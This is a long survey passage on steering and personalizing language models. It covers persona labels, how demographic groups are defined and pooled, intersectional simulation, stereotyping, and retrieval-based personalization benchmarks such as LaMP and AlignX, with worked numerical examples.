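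Both signals take up little space. A hundred-word description fills less than a kilobyte. In the summary experiment, each user's vector took the space of ten words in a model that uses 4,096 numbers per word. That is 40,960 numbers, or about 82 kilobytes at two bytes each. A million such vectors would need 82 gigabytes, while a million separate copies of that 6-billion-parameter model would need 12 million gigabytes. Li and colleagues also tested a more compact version, in which all users share a small set of vectors and each user has only a mixing weight for each one, so ten shared vectors require ten numbers per user. Unlike descriptions, the vectors work only with the model they were trained with, so replacing the model makes them useless.

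### Movement and fidelity

Wu and Bodhwani, who warn against mistaking a changed answer for a faithful one, propose a test that tells them apart:

Δ_g = D(unsteered answers, group g's answers) − D(steered answers, group g's answers)

D is any measure of the distance between two sets of answer frequencies. A simple choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the frequencies. The group's answers must come from real people, for example from a survey. Δ_g is positive only if the label moved the model toward the group.

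One example is the question of when to give a child a phone. The figures here are invented, and they cover a religious community and two models that give the same answers before steering.

| | Wait | Basic phone | Smartphone | Distance from the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group's survey answers | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| Either model without a label | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Model A told the group | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.45 |
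| Model B told the group | 45% | 30% | 25% | 0.05 |

The label shifts Model A strongly in the right direction, since the community favors waiting more than the unsteered model does. But the shift overshoots, so Δ_g is 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25, and the model represents the group worse than it would without the label. Model B changes much less and scores 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The highest possible score here is 0.20, the original distance, so when a model already reproduces a group's views, steering can improve the group's representation only slightly but can make it much worse.

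Wu and Bodhwani add that the improvement should persist when the label is reworded, and that answers should barely change between labels on questions where the groups agree. A model that gives the groups clearly different answers to those questions is reproducing a stereotype.

### How reliably models follow labels

*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions about the views of 60 subreddits, arranged in contrasting pairs such as parents and people who choose not to have children. The best models matched the answer key, which GPT-4o had written from samples of each community's comments, about 65% of the time. Nearly all the models did better with a dozen examples of the community's answers on the same topic than with baseline prompts without them, and some improved further when the community's name was added. Two Claude models instead did best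 with the name alone, perhaps because their training had already taught them more about these communities. The paper reports a human score of 81%, but this seems to be a measure of agreement corrected for chance, and the humans chose between only two options, so it is hard to compare with the models' 65%.

Labels did worse with reward models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) put descriptions of demographic groups in front of the text to be scored and found almost no statistically significant effect. Most reward models matched the groups better without the description. Adding a sentence like this to an existing reward model's input is therefore unlikely to do much to personalize training.

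Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, got better results with surveys from the United States and Germany. They gave each simulated respondent five attributes of a real one, which brought six open models closer to the survey results than using no persona. Personas worked best on contested questions, and choosing the attributes by their correlation with the answers worked better than letting the model choose them. But they compared the models with whole national samples, where one group's errors can cancel another's, so the results do not show a positive Δ_g for any group.

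Longer descriptions do not reliably improve results. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) added education, decision style and background to personas defined by age and gender. The models' internal representations of the personas became more alike, and in one 72-billion-parameter model the average distance between them fell from 14.4 to 5.9. Groups that disagreed strongly in human data often gave similar answers when models played them. In a marketing test, age and gender alone predicted behavior with 62% accuracy, compared with 51% to 53% for detailed customer profiles. These findings are compatible with the survey results if attributes help only when they are relevant to the question, since Fröhling and colleagues selected theirs for each question separately.

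Labels that combine traits people do not expect together may be the hardest for models to follow. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) asked seven models to write statements as, for example, a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Although the prompt stated the unusual view, the models sometimes argued for the stereotypical one. They expressed the requested view 9.7 percentage points less often for such personas than for stereotypical ones, and the gap was nearly 17 points on political topics. GPT-3.5, however, had no such gap on gender topics.

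Those models are now obsolete, and nobody seems to have repeated the test directly on current ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that some combinations of attributes work much better than others of the same size, but did not look separately at combinations that go against stereotype. Such combinations are common among real users. In the survey data that Liu and colleagues analyzed, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

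## How groups are drawn and how well they stand for their members, 2023 to 2026

Labels such as "liberal" and "conservative" misdescribe many of the people who use them, and any other list of groups would misdescribe some people too. Someone has to decide which traits count and where to divide the groups, and the available data often determine those choices. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models steered toward groups, sorts OpinionQA's respondents into 13 groups by politics, gender, education, income and marital status, but not by race, religion or age. It uses broad categories so that every group has enough respondents to give a stable most common answer. The political groups are Democrats and Republicans, including people who only lean toward a party, so anyone without a leaning belongs to neither. The survey offered no third gender category.

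Whether a group's boundaries are good depends on the group's purpose. An auditor who suspects that a model neglects Muslims needs a group for Muslims, however small. A pollster who simulates a national survey needs groups that together include each person exactly once. A developer who trains one assistant per group wants members who agree with one another, and demographic categories often don't provide this. Ali and colleagues found that raters of the same gender, race or politics disagreed about toxicity.

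### Counting each person once

Suppose an assistant combines the views of secular and religious parents, giving each group equal weight. If 80% of secular parents and 20% of religious parents would allow a smartphone, the combined figure is 50%. A developer then splits the religious parents into Catholics and Protestants, who hold the same views, and again gives every group equal weight. The figure drops to (80 + 20 + 20)/3 = 40%, because religious parents now have twice the influence of secular ones.

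Weighting groups by their size avoids this:

P(answer) = Σ w_g × P(answer | g), summed over the groups g

Here w_g is group g's share of the population. Catholics and Protestants divide the old group's weight between them, so the total stays the same. But a group that makes up 2% of the population then gets 2% of the influence, which does little to help a developer protect minorities. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which prompts a model to speak for several groups and combines the results, tests population, equal and inverse weights on the same groups. The choice among them is partly moral, though only population weights are suitable for estimating how common an answer is.

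Weighting groups by population gives the right total only if each person belongs to exactly one group. Suppose six of ten people are women and five are over 65. Three are older women, and two are younger men. If only the three older women want answer A, its true support is 30%. But support is 50% among the women and 60% among the over-65s, and averaging these in proportion to group size gives about 55%. This counts the older women twice and leaves out the younger men. To get the right total, the pollster has to divide the ten people into older women, younger women, older men and younger men.

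A model can get the total right and still make large errors for individual groups, as in the earlier example from Wu and Bodhwani of a model that swaps the answers of two equal groups. With two possible answers, A and B, the total variation distance measures these errors.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who choose A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| The model's probability of A | 20% | 80% | 50% |
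| Total variation distance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

For each group, the distance is half the sum of |0.8 − 0.2| and |0.2 − 0.8|, which is 0.6, so six in ten members would have to change their answer to match the model. The example is hypothetical, but the same arithmetic applies to groups within a population. A model could match women as a whole while reversing the answers of younger and older women, so there is always a reason to look at smaller groups.

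### Three people to a cell

Dividing respondents by several traits at once soon leaves very few people in each group. Two genders, six age bands, five education levels and eight religions make 2 × 6 × 5 × 8 = 480 cells. A dataset with 1,500 respondents, about the size of PRISM, has on average three people in each cell, and real respondents are spread very unevenly across cells. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) describes a survey of 2,002 people in which most of the cells were empty or sparse.

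Even 25 people in a cell would not be many. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. With p = 0.5 and n = 25 the margin is about 20 percentage points, so a measured 50% is compatible with anything from 30% to 70%. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 384 people per cell, or some 184,000 in all 480.

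Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, used 15 surveys from Pew's national panel, each with between 2,500 and 10,200 respondents. Even at that size, a typical survey includes only about thirty Black Republicans. To measure how far two sets of answers differ by chance alone, they split each real group into random halves and compared them. The average distance was 0.08 for groups defined by one trait, 0.12 for two traits and 0.15 for three. A model whose answers differ from a three-trait group's by 0.15 may therefore be no worse than a second sample of the same people.

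### Borrowing information from other groups

Statisticians have a standard remedy for small cells, called partial pooling. They estimate each cell partly from its own members and partly from everyone else, and rely more on everyone else when the cell is small. Si (2020), in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, gives the approximate formula:

estimate for cell j = (ȳ_j + δ_j × ȳ)/(1 + δ_j), with δ_j = σ_j²/(n_j × σ_θ²)

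ȳ_j is the average answer in the cell and ȳ is the average in the whole sample. The shrinkage factor δ_j sets how far the estimate moves toward the overall average. It rises with σ_j², the variance of answers within the cell, and falls with the number of people in the cell, n_j, and with σ_θ², the variance between the true averages of different cells.

Suppose two thirds of a cell's respondents choose A, compared with 50% of the whole sample. Assume the variance within the cell is 0.25, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer, and the true averages of cells typically differ from the overall average by 10 percentage points, so σ_θ² is 0.01. With three respondents, δ is 8.3 and the estimate is 52%. With 25 respondents, δ is 1 and the estimate is 58%, halfway between the cell's average and the whole sample's. With 400 respondents, the estimate is 66%.

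The formula assumes that the cells are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the answers, nobody has reason to expect one cell to be higher than another. This is rarely true of social groups. If three devout elderly respondents all reject something that most people accept, the formula treats their agreement as mostly chance and moves their estimate most of the way to the majority's. Si warns of this over-shrinking, which would have the same effect on a small minority as training on pooled preferences already does.

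The remedy is to replace ȳ with a prediction based on known attributes of the cell's members, such as age and religion. The estimate for a small cell of older Catholic women then moves toward the answer predicted from their age, religion and gender, and the exchangeability assumption applies only to whatever the prediction misses. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses this method to audit models. It pools groups that share an attribute, mainly to get steadier estimates for groups of 25 people or fewer. Wu and Bodhwani accept partial pooling for sparse groups as long as researchers state their pooling assumptions.

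### Do identities add up?

Predicting a small group's answers from its separate traits works best if the effects of those traits add up. If 50% of the population supports a policy, 60% of young people do and 35% of religious people do, addition predicts 60 + 35 − 50 = 45% among young religious people. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this rule on every pair of traits with enough respondents. Real groups came very close to it, with a typical weight of 0.95 on each trait, where 1 would be perfect addition. Groups defined by more traits also differed more from the population. After correction for sampling noise, the squared distance from the population's answers was 2.5 times as large for three-trait groups as for one-trait groups. So a small group can differ considerably from the population and still be predictable from the larger groups its members belong to.

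Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, reached a different conclusion about judgments of chatbots. They analyzed how 252 people in the United States and India rated the safety of 1,340 conversations, and found strong effects of race and gender in combination, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Their model used a form of partial pooling, but some of the groups were tiny, with only ten Indigenous raters, for example. Pew's multiple-choice questions, however, may not capture experiences specific to people with a certain combination of traits. Adding the effects of separate traits looks like a reasonable starting point for opinion surveys in the United States, but it is much less certain whether this works for judgments of conversations.

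When language models predict the answers of a group defined by several traits, they mostly rely on one trait. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on groups with one, two or three traits. A model makes a characteristic error for each trait, such as overstating how much Republicans worry about crime. If it used both traits of a Black Republican, its error for the pair should resemble the sum of its errors for "Black" and for "Republican". In 75% to 81% of cases, the error for one trait alone was a better match. Because this happens fairly often by chance, the researchers also simulated the results for a model that added traits perfectly and for one that ignored a trait completely. On a scale from 0 for perfect addition to 1 for ignoring a trait, the models scored between 0.83 and 0.95. Telling a model to use both traits, or to reason step by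 step, did not help.

The models also tended to retain the wrong trait. Race and religion had the strongest influence on real answers, but the models retained race 9.5 percentage points less often, and religion 5 points less often, than that influence warranted. Asking a model to simulate a small group is therefore a poor substitute for finding its members. GPT-4o-mini's predictions for two-trait groups had an average error of 0.238, compared with 0.062 from adding up the real survey figures for the two larger groups.

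Liu, Diab and Fried found that models struggle with personas whose views go against stereotype. Rennard and Xypolopoulos saw the same pattern in their raw data, with high errors for groups such as Republican atheists, but it disappeared once they accounted for the small number of real people in such groups. Their tests used survey answers instead of written statements, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other, but unusual combinations of traits may be no harder for models than ordinary ones.

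### How much a group tells about a person

A reliable figure for a group may still be a poor guide to its individual members. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) used regression on ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. It measured how much of the variation in ratings the raters' recorded characteristics could explain. These were mostly demographic, though some datasets also covered attitudes and behavior. The share never exceeded 10.6%. Knowing a characteristic that explains 10% of the variance reduces the typical size of a prediction error by only about 5%, since √0.9 ≈ 0.95. Similar information explained about 72% of the variation in votes in the 2012 US presidential election, so how well groups predict their members' choices depends heavily on the choice. Rating a piece of text seems closer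 than voting to what an assistant's users do.

The language models Hu and Collier tested are obsolete, but their regressions describe people and don't depend on those models. The regressions can still miss some patterns because they are linear and have no interaction terms, and the datasets lacked many traits that might matter, such as personality and detailed moral beliefs.

Groups are also often drawn by country. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten recent models with 50,116 people in 30 countries who had answered the European Social Survey. They scored how closely each model's answers matched each person's, then tried to predict the scores from country, from 15 social and demographic variables, and from both. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in scores, depending on the model, which was at least about as much as the 15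 variables together. Country and demographics combined explained 28% to 43%, so most of the variation was between people with the same country and demographics. Giving every country the same demographic makeup hardly changed the differences between countries.

Which boundary mattered depended on the questions. With only the 21 questions about personal values, such as the importance of tradition, country explained much less for most of the models. Allowing traits to interact hardly improved the predictions, which is further evidence that their effects are mostly additive. Wightman and colleagues left out respondents who chose "other" as their gender because there were too few. They cite an old argument in communication research that such categories are invented and may mainly serve their inventors.

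### Exaggerated differences and vanished ones

When models simulate respondents, group membership often predicts the answers better than it does for real people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the real share was about 1.5%, while the simulated share reached 67% in one case. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models overstated the majority opinion within groups on abortion and immigration.

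This seems to conflict with the finding by Bhattacharyya and colleagues that personas became more alike as descriptions grew longer. The results differ partly because their longer descriptions added traits, whereas the political comparison concerned one trait at a time. A model can exaggerate the effect of "Republican" and still make little use of the traits listed after it. The effect of added detail also varied with training. It brought personas closer together by 20% to 35% in base models, which had not been trained as assistants, and by up to 59% in models that had. Prompt length did not explain the effect, because expanding a description beyond 2,000 tokens (word fragments) while keeping the traits fixed did not make personas steadily more alike.

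Their evidence on real groups is weaker. They took pairs of groups that differed greatly in human data on political opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites, and checked whether the pairs that differed most among people also differed most in the models. The best correlation was 0.30, and GPT-4o's on websites was −0.37. But each group could combine up to four traits, which produced many small groups, and the largest measured differences between them probably reflect a good deal of sampling noise. Selecting only strongly divided pairs also narrows the range of differences, which tends to lower a correlation. Combining education with gender worked fairly well, while adding income or political identity often made the match worse.

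Researchers also disagree about variety within groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that a group's simulated answers were more spread out than its real ones, the opposite of the result on abortion and immigration. They mostly asked a model to distribute 1,000 imaginary respondents among the answer options, which may explain some of the difference.

### Better averages, fewer individuals

If half of a group answers 2 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 4, a model that always answers 3 matches the group's average but none of its members. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested whether giving models demographic profiles has this effect. They took 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and had seven models answer 55 of its questions. The models answered once with no information about the respondent and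 once with a profile giving age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.

Accuracy was the correlation between the model's answers and those of the real person. The profile raised it in five of the seven models, from 0.34 to 0.61 in Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.58 to 0.61 in GPT-5.1. To measure the loss of individuality, Zhong and colleagues calculated the typical answers of each demographic group and counted the people for whom

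distance(model's answers, group's typical answers) < distance(person's own answers, group's typical answers)

Another group member, chosen at random, would meet this condition about 50% of the time. With profiles, the figure was 81% for GPT-5.1 and 83% for Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate model. It exceeded 50% for all five models that gained accuracy, and was higher than expected by chance, which the researchers estimated by shuffling the group labels 10,000 times.

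Some of this compression is unavoidable. A forecaster who knows only someone's group minimizes expected squared error by predicting the group's average, and would score close to 100% on this measure. Partial pooling similarly pulls the estimate for a cell with few respondents toward a broader average. The high figures therefore reflect how little a profile contains as well as how models use it. But this compression does not always improve accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the profile moved predictions for 69% of people toward their group and lowered accuracy from 0.60 to 0.55.

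Zhong and colleagues also replaced each demographic profile with a conversation about careers or investments that GPT-5 had written from the profile. The average share of people drawn toward their group fell from 66% to 44%. In a check on 80 real conversations from PRISM, three of four models also moved away from the group's typical answers. Moving away from the group does not necessarily bring a model closer to the person, and GPT-5.1 was less accurate with the GPT-5 conversations (0.54 and 0.57) than with no information (0.58). Because those conversations were based on demographic profiles, they probably contained little about what made each respondent different. The PRISM check measured only the distance from the group.

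### Why auditors still need groups

Groups are still useful for audits. Wu and Bodhwani consider demographic labels most defensible for defining and auditing a population, and least defensible as a guide to what a member thinks, which an audit doesn't require. In one conversation that Homan and colleagues analyzed, a user proposed to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 US raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters. With so few people, the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points, but a developer who looked only at the total would not know there was a gap to investigate.

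The European comparison shows the same use on a larger scale. Among the demographic groups, Muslims' answers matched the models' least closely, averaging 0.035 below the overall score across the ten models on a scale from 0 to 1. People who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority also scored below average, as did people who struggled to live on their income. The largest gap between countries, 0.09 between Sweden and Bulgaria, was wider than any between demographic groups. The differences are modest but consistently favor people who are already better off. A developer can find them with anonymous survey data, without storing anything about any user, whereas a system that serves only individuals could neglect a whole minority without anyone noticing.

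### Groups inferred from behavior

Developers can also ignore demographic labels and have an algorithm group people by their choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues did with their simulated users. This can reveal shared tastes that cut across every demographic category. Wightman and colleagues acknowledge that people with a minority view may have something in common that the standard categories miss.

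A clustering algorithm will return clusters even when users don't form natural groups. Suppose that users' preferred answer length is spread evenly from very short to very long. Splitting this range into K equal parts and predicting the middle of each part explains 1 − 1/K² of the variance, which is 75% for two clusters, 89% for three and 94% for four. Each added cluster improves the prediction, even though users just either side of a boundary have almost identical preferences.

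Even when the data divides into real clusters, those clusters may not be communities. A cluster of people who like short answers might contain experts who know the background, commuters reading on their phones and people who find long texts tiring. They would agree about length and perhaps nothing else, so giving them all the same medical advice would make no sense. An expert may also want long answers about an unfamiliar subject, and so belong to different clusters depending on the topic. Because the cluster has no name that its members would recognize, nobody can ask them whether it represents them fairly.

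Wu and Bodhwani suggest several checks before anyone treats a cluster as a social group. The cluster should reappear when researchers repeat the analysis on a different sample of the data, and real people should confirm any description attached to it. It should also predict answers to new questions, and do so better than simple labels or a few of a person's own earlier answers. If it can't beat those earlier answers, the developer might as well use them directly.

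## Retrieving a user's history and profile, 2023 to 2026

An assistant can use a person's earlier answers without assigning that person to a group. For each request, a search program picks the most relevant records from the user's history and adds them to the prompt of one shared model. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, is also used to give models up-to-date facts from documents.

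### From stored records to a prompt

Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *LaMP*, described the procedure that most later work on personalization follows. It has four steps:

1. Store records of the user's behavior. Each one pairs a situation with what the user did, such as a question and the answer they chose, or a product review and the stars they gave.
2. Turn each record into a vector. A separate embedding model does this, giving texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers.
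3. When a request arrives, turn it into a vector too and find the k records whose vectors are closest.
4. Insert those records and the request into a template, and send the result to the model.

In symbols,

prompt = φ_p(x, R(φ_q(x), P_u, k))

where x is the request, P_u is user u's stored history, φ_q turns the request into a search query, R is the retriever that returns k records, and φ_p is the template. *Understanding the Role of User Profile* (2024) uses the same three functions to describe existing methods in general.

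Suppose a parent asks whether to give a ten-year-old a smartphone, and the system has three records of this parent's earlier choices. In this invented example, each vector has only three numbers, for children, gadgets and office work. The request's vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0). All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

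| Stored record | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about tablet rules for a daughter, and chose time limits over a ban | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 |
| Asked which phone takes the best photos, and chose the most expensive one | (0, 1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Asked for a spreadsheet formula, and chose a two-line answer over a long one | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

With k = 2, only the first two records go into the prompt. The first is useful because it suggests that this parent accepts devices with limits. The second was retrieved only because it concerns phones, and it could lead the model to recommend an expensive camera phone for a child. The third, which shows that this user likes short answers, is left out. Similarity search finds records about the same subject as the query, so it can miss the many preferences that apply to every subject.

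Some retrievers don't use vectors. BM25, an older method, looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. A retriever can also return the newest records.

### What LaMP rewards

LaMP is also the name of the benchmark that Salemi and colleagues built to test the procedure. It has seven tasks.

| Task | What the model must produce | The user's history |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Which of two papers an author will cite | The author's own papers |
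| Movie tagging | One of 15 tags for a film | Films the user has tagged |
| Product rating | The stars that go with a review | Earlier reviews and stars |
| News headline | A headline for an article | The journalist's articles and headlines |
| Scholarly title | A title for an abstract | The author's abstracts and titles |
| Email subject | A subject line for an email | Earlier emails and subjects |
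| Tweet | A paraphrase in the user's style | Earlier tweets |

The main score is the share of correct answers for citations and tags, and the average error in stars for ratings. The four writing tasks use ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that the model's text shares with the user's own text. Retrieval improved a small model trained for these tasks by 23.5% on average, and a larger model without such training by 12.2%.

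These tasks mostly measure habits of tagging, rating and writing. A model could learn how a journalist writes headlines without learning anything about what the journalist thinks is right, and no task tests how an assistant should answer a contested question. The rating task leaves little room for personalization, because the rating can mostly be predicted from the review itself. The small model's average error was 0.275 stars without any history, and the best use of history reduced it to 0.236. ROUGE also gives a low score to a headline in exactly the right style if its words differ from the original's. *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) later introduced a benchmark of questions that need long answers, on which personal context improved results by up to 39%.

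A record can also help for reasons that have nothing to do with the person. On the email task, the small model scored 0.379 without any stored record and 0.473 with a random email from the whole pool of users. A random email by the right user raised the score only slightly more, to 0.486, and the best match from that user's history raised it to 0.586. A stranger's email therefore produced almost half of the total gain, presumably by showing the model what a subject line in this collection looks like.

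Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, found a way to separate the two effects. They swap one of the user's records for similar records from other people and compare how much each helps the model predict the user's real output:

specificity = max(0, gain from the user's record) − average of max(0, gain from each replacement)

If the user's record improves the prediction by 0.30 and the replacements improve it by 0.25 on average (invented figures), only 0.05 of the improvement is specific to that user. Liu and colleagues trained a small controller that adds records one at a time and stops when another would not help enough to justify its length. The controller favors records with high specificity and can select none. With Qwen3.5-9B as the main model, it beat eight other retrieval methods on all six LaMP tasks tested, though by small margins. It got 68.6% of citations right,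 compared with 67.1% for the next-best method and 63.1% for BM25.

### Retrieval against private adapters

Salemi and colleagues chose retrieval partly because they thought training a separate model for each of millions of users would take too many resources. Low-rank adapters greatly reduce the resources needed, and Salemi and Zamani (2024) compared them with retrieval on all seven LaMP tasks in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. The base model was the 11-billion-parameter FlanT5-XXL. One version received four retrieved records per request, and another used an adapter trained only on the user's history.

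Retrieval improved on the unpersonalized model by 14.92% on average, adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. The retrieval figure depends on a trained selector that picks the best search method for each request. With the selector, retrieval raised movie-tagging accuracy from 0.359 to 0.430, compared with 0.387 for BM25 alone. The gains varied widely by task. Citation accuracy rose by about a third, from 0.502 to 0.672, but scores for scholarly titles hardly changed. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani, 2024) had already shown that training the retrieval step improved on the best previous LaMP results by 5.5% on average.

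The comparison put adapters at a disadvantage in two ways. First, each user had little training data, with average histories ranging from 16 tweets to 205 news articles. In five of the seven tasks, adapters were more likely to help users with longer histories, while retrieval overall became less likely to help as histories grew, probably because the right records were harder to find. Second, some adapters were trained on a different task from the one they were tested on. An author's past papers don't show which of two candidates the author would have cited, so Salemi and Zamani trained the citation adapters to write abstracts from titles. Unsurprisingly, their accuracy stayed at 0.506, about chance.

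FlanT5-XXL dates from 2022 and was limited to 512 input tokens in these experiments. The result is good evidence that retrieval was the better choice for short histories and models of that kind, but it doesn't establish whether the same is true of today's models.

### Choosing examples that show a group's norms

Retrieval can serve groups as well as individuals if the stored records are the group's ratings. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Spica*, argue that similarity is then a poor guide by itself, since the closest example may be one on which the group has no clear view. Their system stores scenarios, each consisting of a prompt, several kinds of response, and separate ratings from individual members of the group. It scores every scenario on two more qualities:

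stability = −(variance between members' ratings of a response), averaged over responses

contrast = variance between one member's ratings of the responses, averaged over members

Suppose two members rate two responses, a refusal and a balanced explanation, from 1 to 5. If both give the refusal 1 and the explanation 5, stability is 0, the maximum, and contrast is 4, so the example shows a clear norm. If both give everything a 3, stability is still 0 but contrast is 0, so the example gives the model no information about the group's preferences. If one member rates the responses 1 and 5 and the other rates them 5 and 1, contrast is 4 but stability is −4, because the members have strong but opposite opinions. Spica combines stability and contrast with similarity, using weights fitted separately for each group. In Spica's most successful version, the prompt includes both the group's favorite response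 and its least favorite.

Chen and colleagues collected ratings from 544 people in four US groups, defined by party and by whether they regularly took part in religious activities. Another 120 people then rated GPT-4o's answers to new prompts on a five-point scale. The table shows how much higher or lower each group rated the adapted answers than GPT-4o's ordinary ones.

| Group | Similarity only | Spica |
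|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

With ordinary retrieval, Republicans rated the answers lower than unadapted ones, even though the examples came from Republicans' own ratings. Spica removed this disadvantage, but non-religious Democrats lost part of their gain. The effects are tiny for a five-point scale, and the overall improvement was not statistically significant. The 0.16-point gain for non-religious Republicans was significant (p = 0.044), but with four groups and two prompt formats tested, one such result could easily be chance. The study also guaranteed only two ratings per group for each scenario, so its measure of whether a group agrees is very noisy. On the smaller Llama 3 8B, Spica made almost no difference.

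### AlignX and its million users

The methods described so far rely on the main model to infer what a few records imply about a user. In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to do this. They started with 90 preference dimensions. Some come from psychology, such as agreeableness and the need for autonomy, some from alignment research, such as concern for truthfulness, and 43 are interests, such as parenting or cars. A person's preference on each dimension is positive, negative or neutral, which allows 3⁹⁰ (about 9 × 10⁴²) combinations.

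No dataset records the preferences of a million people in such detail, so Li and colleagues constructed one, called AlignX. It has 1,311,622 examples, of which 93% come from the Reddit comments that Kumar and colleagues had collected for ComPO and the rest from existing alignment datasets. Each Reddit example was made as follows:

1. A language model rates all the comments under a post on the 90 dimensions.
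2. An algorithm sorts the comments into three clusters and draws two comments from different clusters. It labels one of them "preferred" at random.
3. The system searches other posts for 16 comments that resemble the preferred one, and for 16 pairs of comments that show a similar contrast. These become the user's history.
4. A language model reads the two original comments and describes a person who would prefer the first.

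The "user" in such an example is therefore a composite of comments by many anonymous people, and nobody made the recorded choice. The million in the title seems to refer to the dataset's 1,210,986 distinct combinations of preferences. It does not refer to a test on a million live users.

Li and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train Llama-3.1-8B on these examples in two ways. In-context alignment puts the history and description in the prompt. Preference-bridged alignment first uses another model to translate each record into directions on the 90 dimensions. It then averages these directions and writes the non-neutral ones as a short text, such as "Low Agreeableness, Concise communication style". The trained model receives only this text and the request.

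The AlignX paper reports an average accuracy gain of 17.06% over ordinary assistants on four benchmarks. Accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which the model favors the preferred answer more strongly than a reference model does. UF-P-4 tests general qualities such as honesty, PRISM contains real people's choices, P-Soups uses the simulated preferences from *Personalized Soups*, and the fourth is a held-out part of AlignX.

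| Accuracy (%) | UF-P-4 | PRISM | P-Soups | AlignX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three ordinary 7–8B models | 59.4 | 66.9 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
| In-context, 7% of the data | 61.2 | 76.7 | 76.5 | 70.9 |
| In-context, all data | 63.0 | 68.2 | 63.3 | 75.2 |
| Preference-bridged, all data | 53.1 | 55.9 | 81.7 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 67.5 | 83.3 | 48.2 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 65.8 | 83.7 | 68.9 | 68.1 |

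The paper's gains came from different versions of its model. The in-context model trained on 7% of the data gained 9.8 percentage points on PRISM, and the preference-bridged model trained on all the data gained 32.3 points on P-Soups. On PRISM, the only one of the four built from individual people's histories, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 did better without special training than any trained version. The comparison is rough, because these two models chose an answer outright instead of having their probabilities measured, but it suggests that a strong general model can already make good use of a real history. Both models are now old, and a preprint from May 2025 already contained the main figures.

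The results on AlignX's own test set need even more caution. Accuracy reached 91% when the model received the written description but only about 60% when it received past comments or choices. A language model wrote the description after being given both answers and told which one to favor, so the description partly gives away the answer. A deployed system has only the user's past behavior, so the 60% is a better guide to how it would perform.

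With just two past interactions, the trained model chose correctly 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ordinary models reached at most 51% with sixteen interactions. Li and colleagues present this as robustness to limited data, and the trained model does learn something from two interactions, but the practical gain over chance is small. With sixteen interactions, the preference-bridged version reached 59%.

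The two trained versions respond to the user's history. When Li and colleagues reversed all the preferences in it, these versions reversed about 60% of their choices on P-Soups, compared with 5% to 15% for ordinary models. The weak step is inferring preferences from the history. The preference-bridged model's accuracy on AlignX rose from 71% to 91% when it received the correct preference directions instead of inferred ones. The inference step finds most real preferences but produces even more false ones. Only 36% of its positive labels and 42% of its negative labels were correct.

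### Readable records, longer prompts

Retrieval's main practical advantage is that it stores each user's state as ordinary text. New records take effect immediately, without retraining. A developer who replaces the main model can keep all the histories, whereas P-RLHF's learned vectors become useless. Deletion is easy too, because a deleted record can't enter a prompt, provided that no copy survives in a log, a training set or a written summary of the user. Commercial assistants with memory features face the problem of surviving copies on a larger scale.

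Text also lets people see what the system relies on. A parent who learns that a question about phone cameras influenced advice about a child can delete the record or tell the assistant to ignore it. Correcting the system is harder when it stores conclusions about the user. A list of preferences like AlignX's is readable, but with error rates like those above, users would have to correct more than half of the positive and negative entries.

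Storing users' histories is cheap. Suppose each user has 1,000 records of 200 words, and each record's vector has 1,024 numbers. At six bytes per word and two per number, the text takes 1.2 megabytes and the vectors about 2, so a million users need roughly 3.2 terabytes, about 40 times the space of P-RLHF's vectors.

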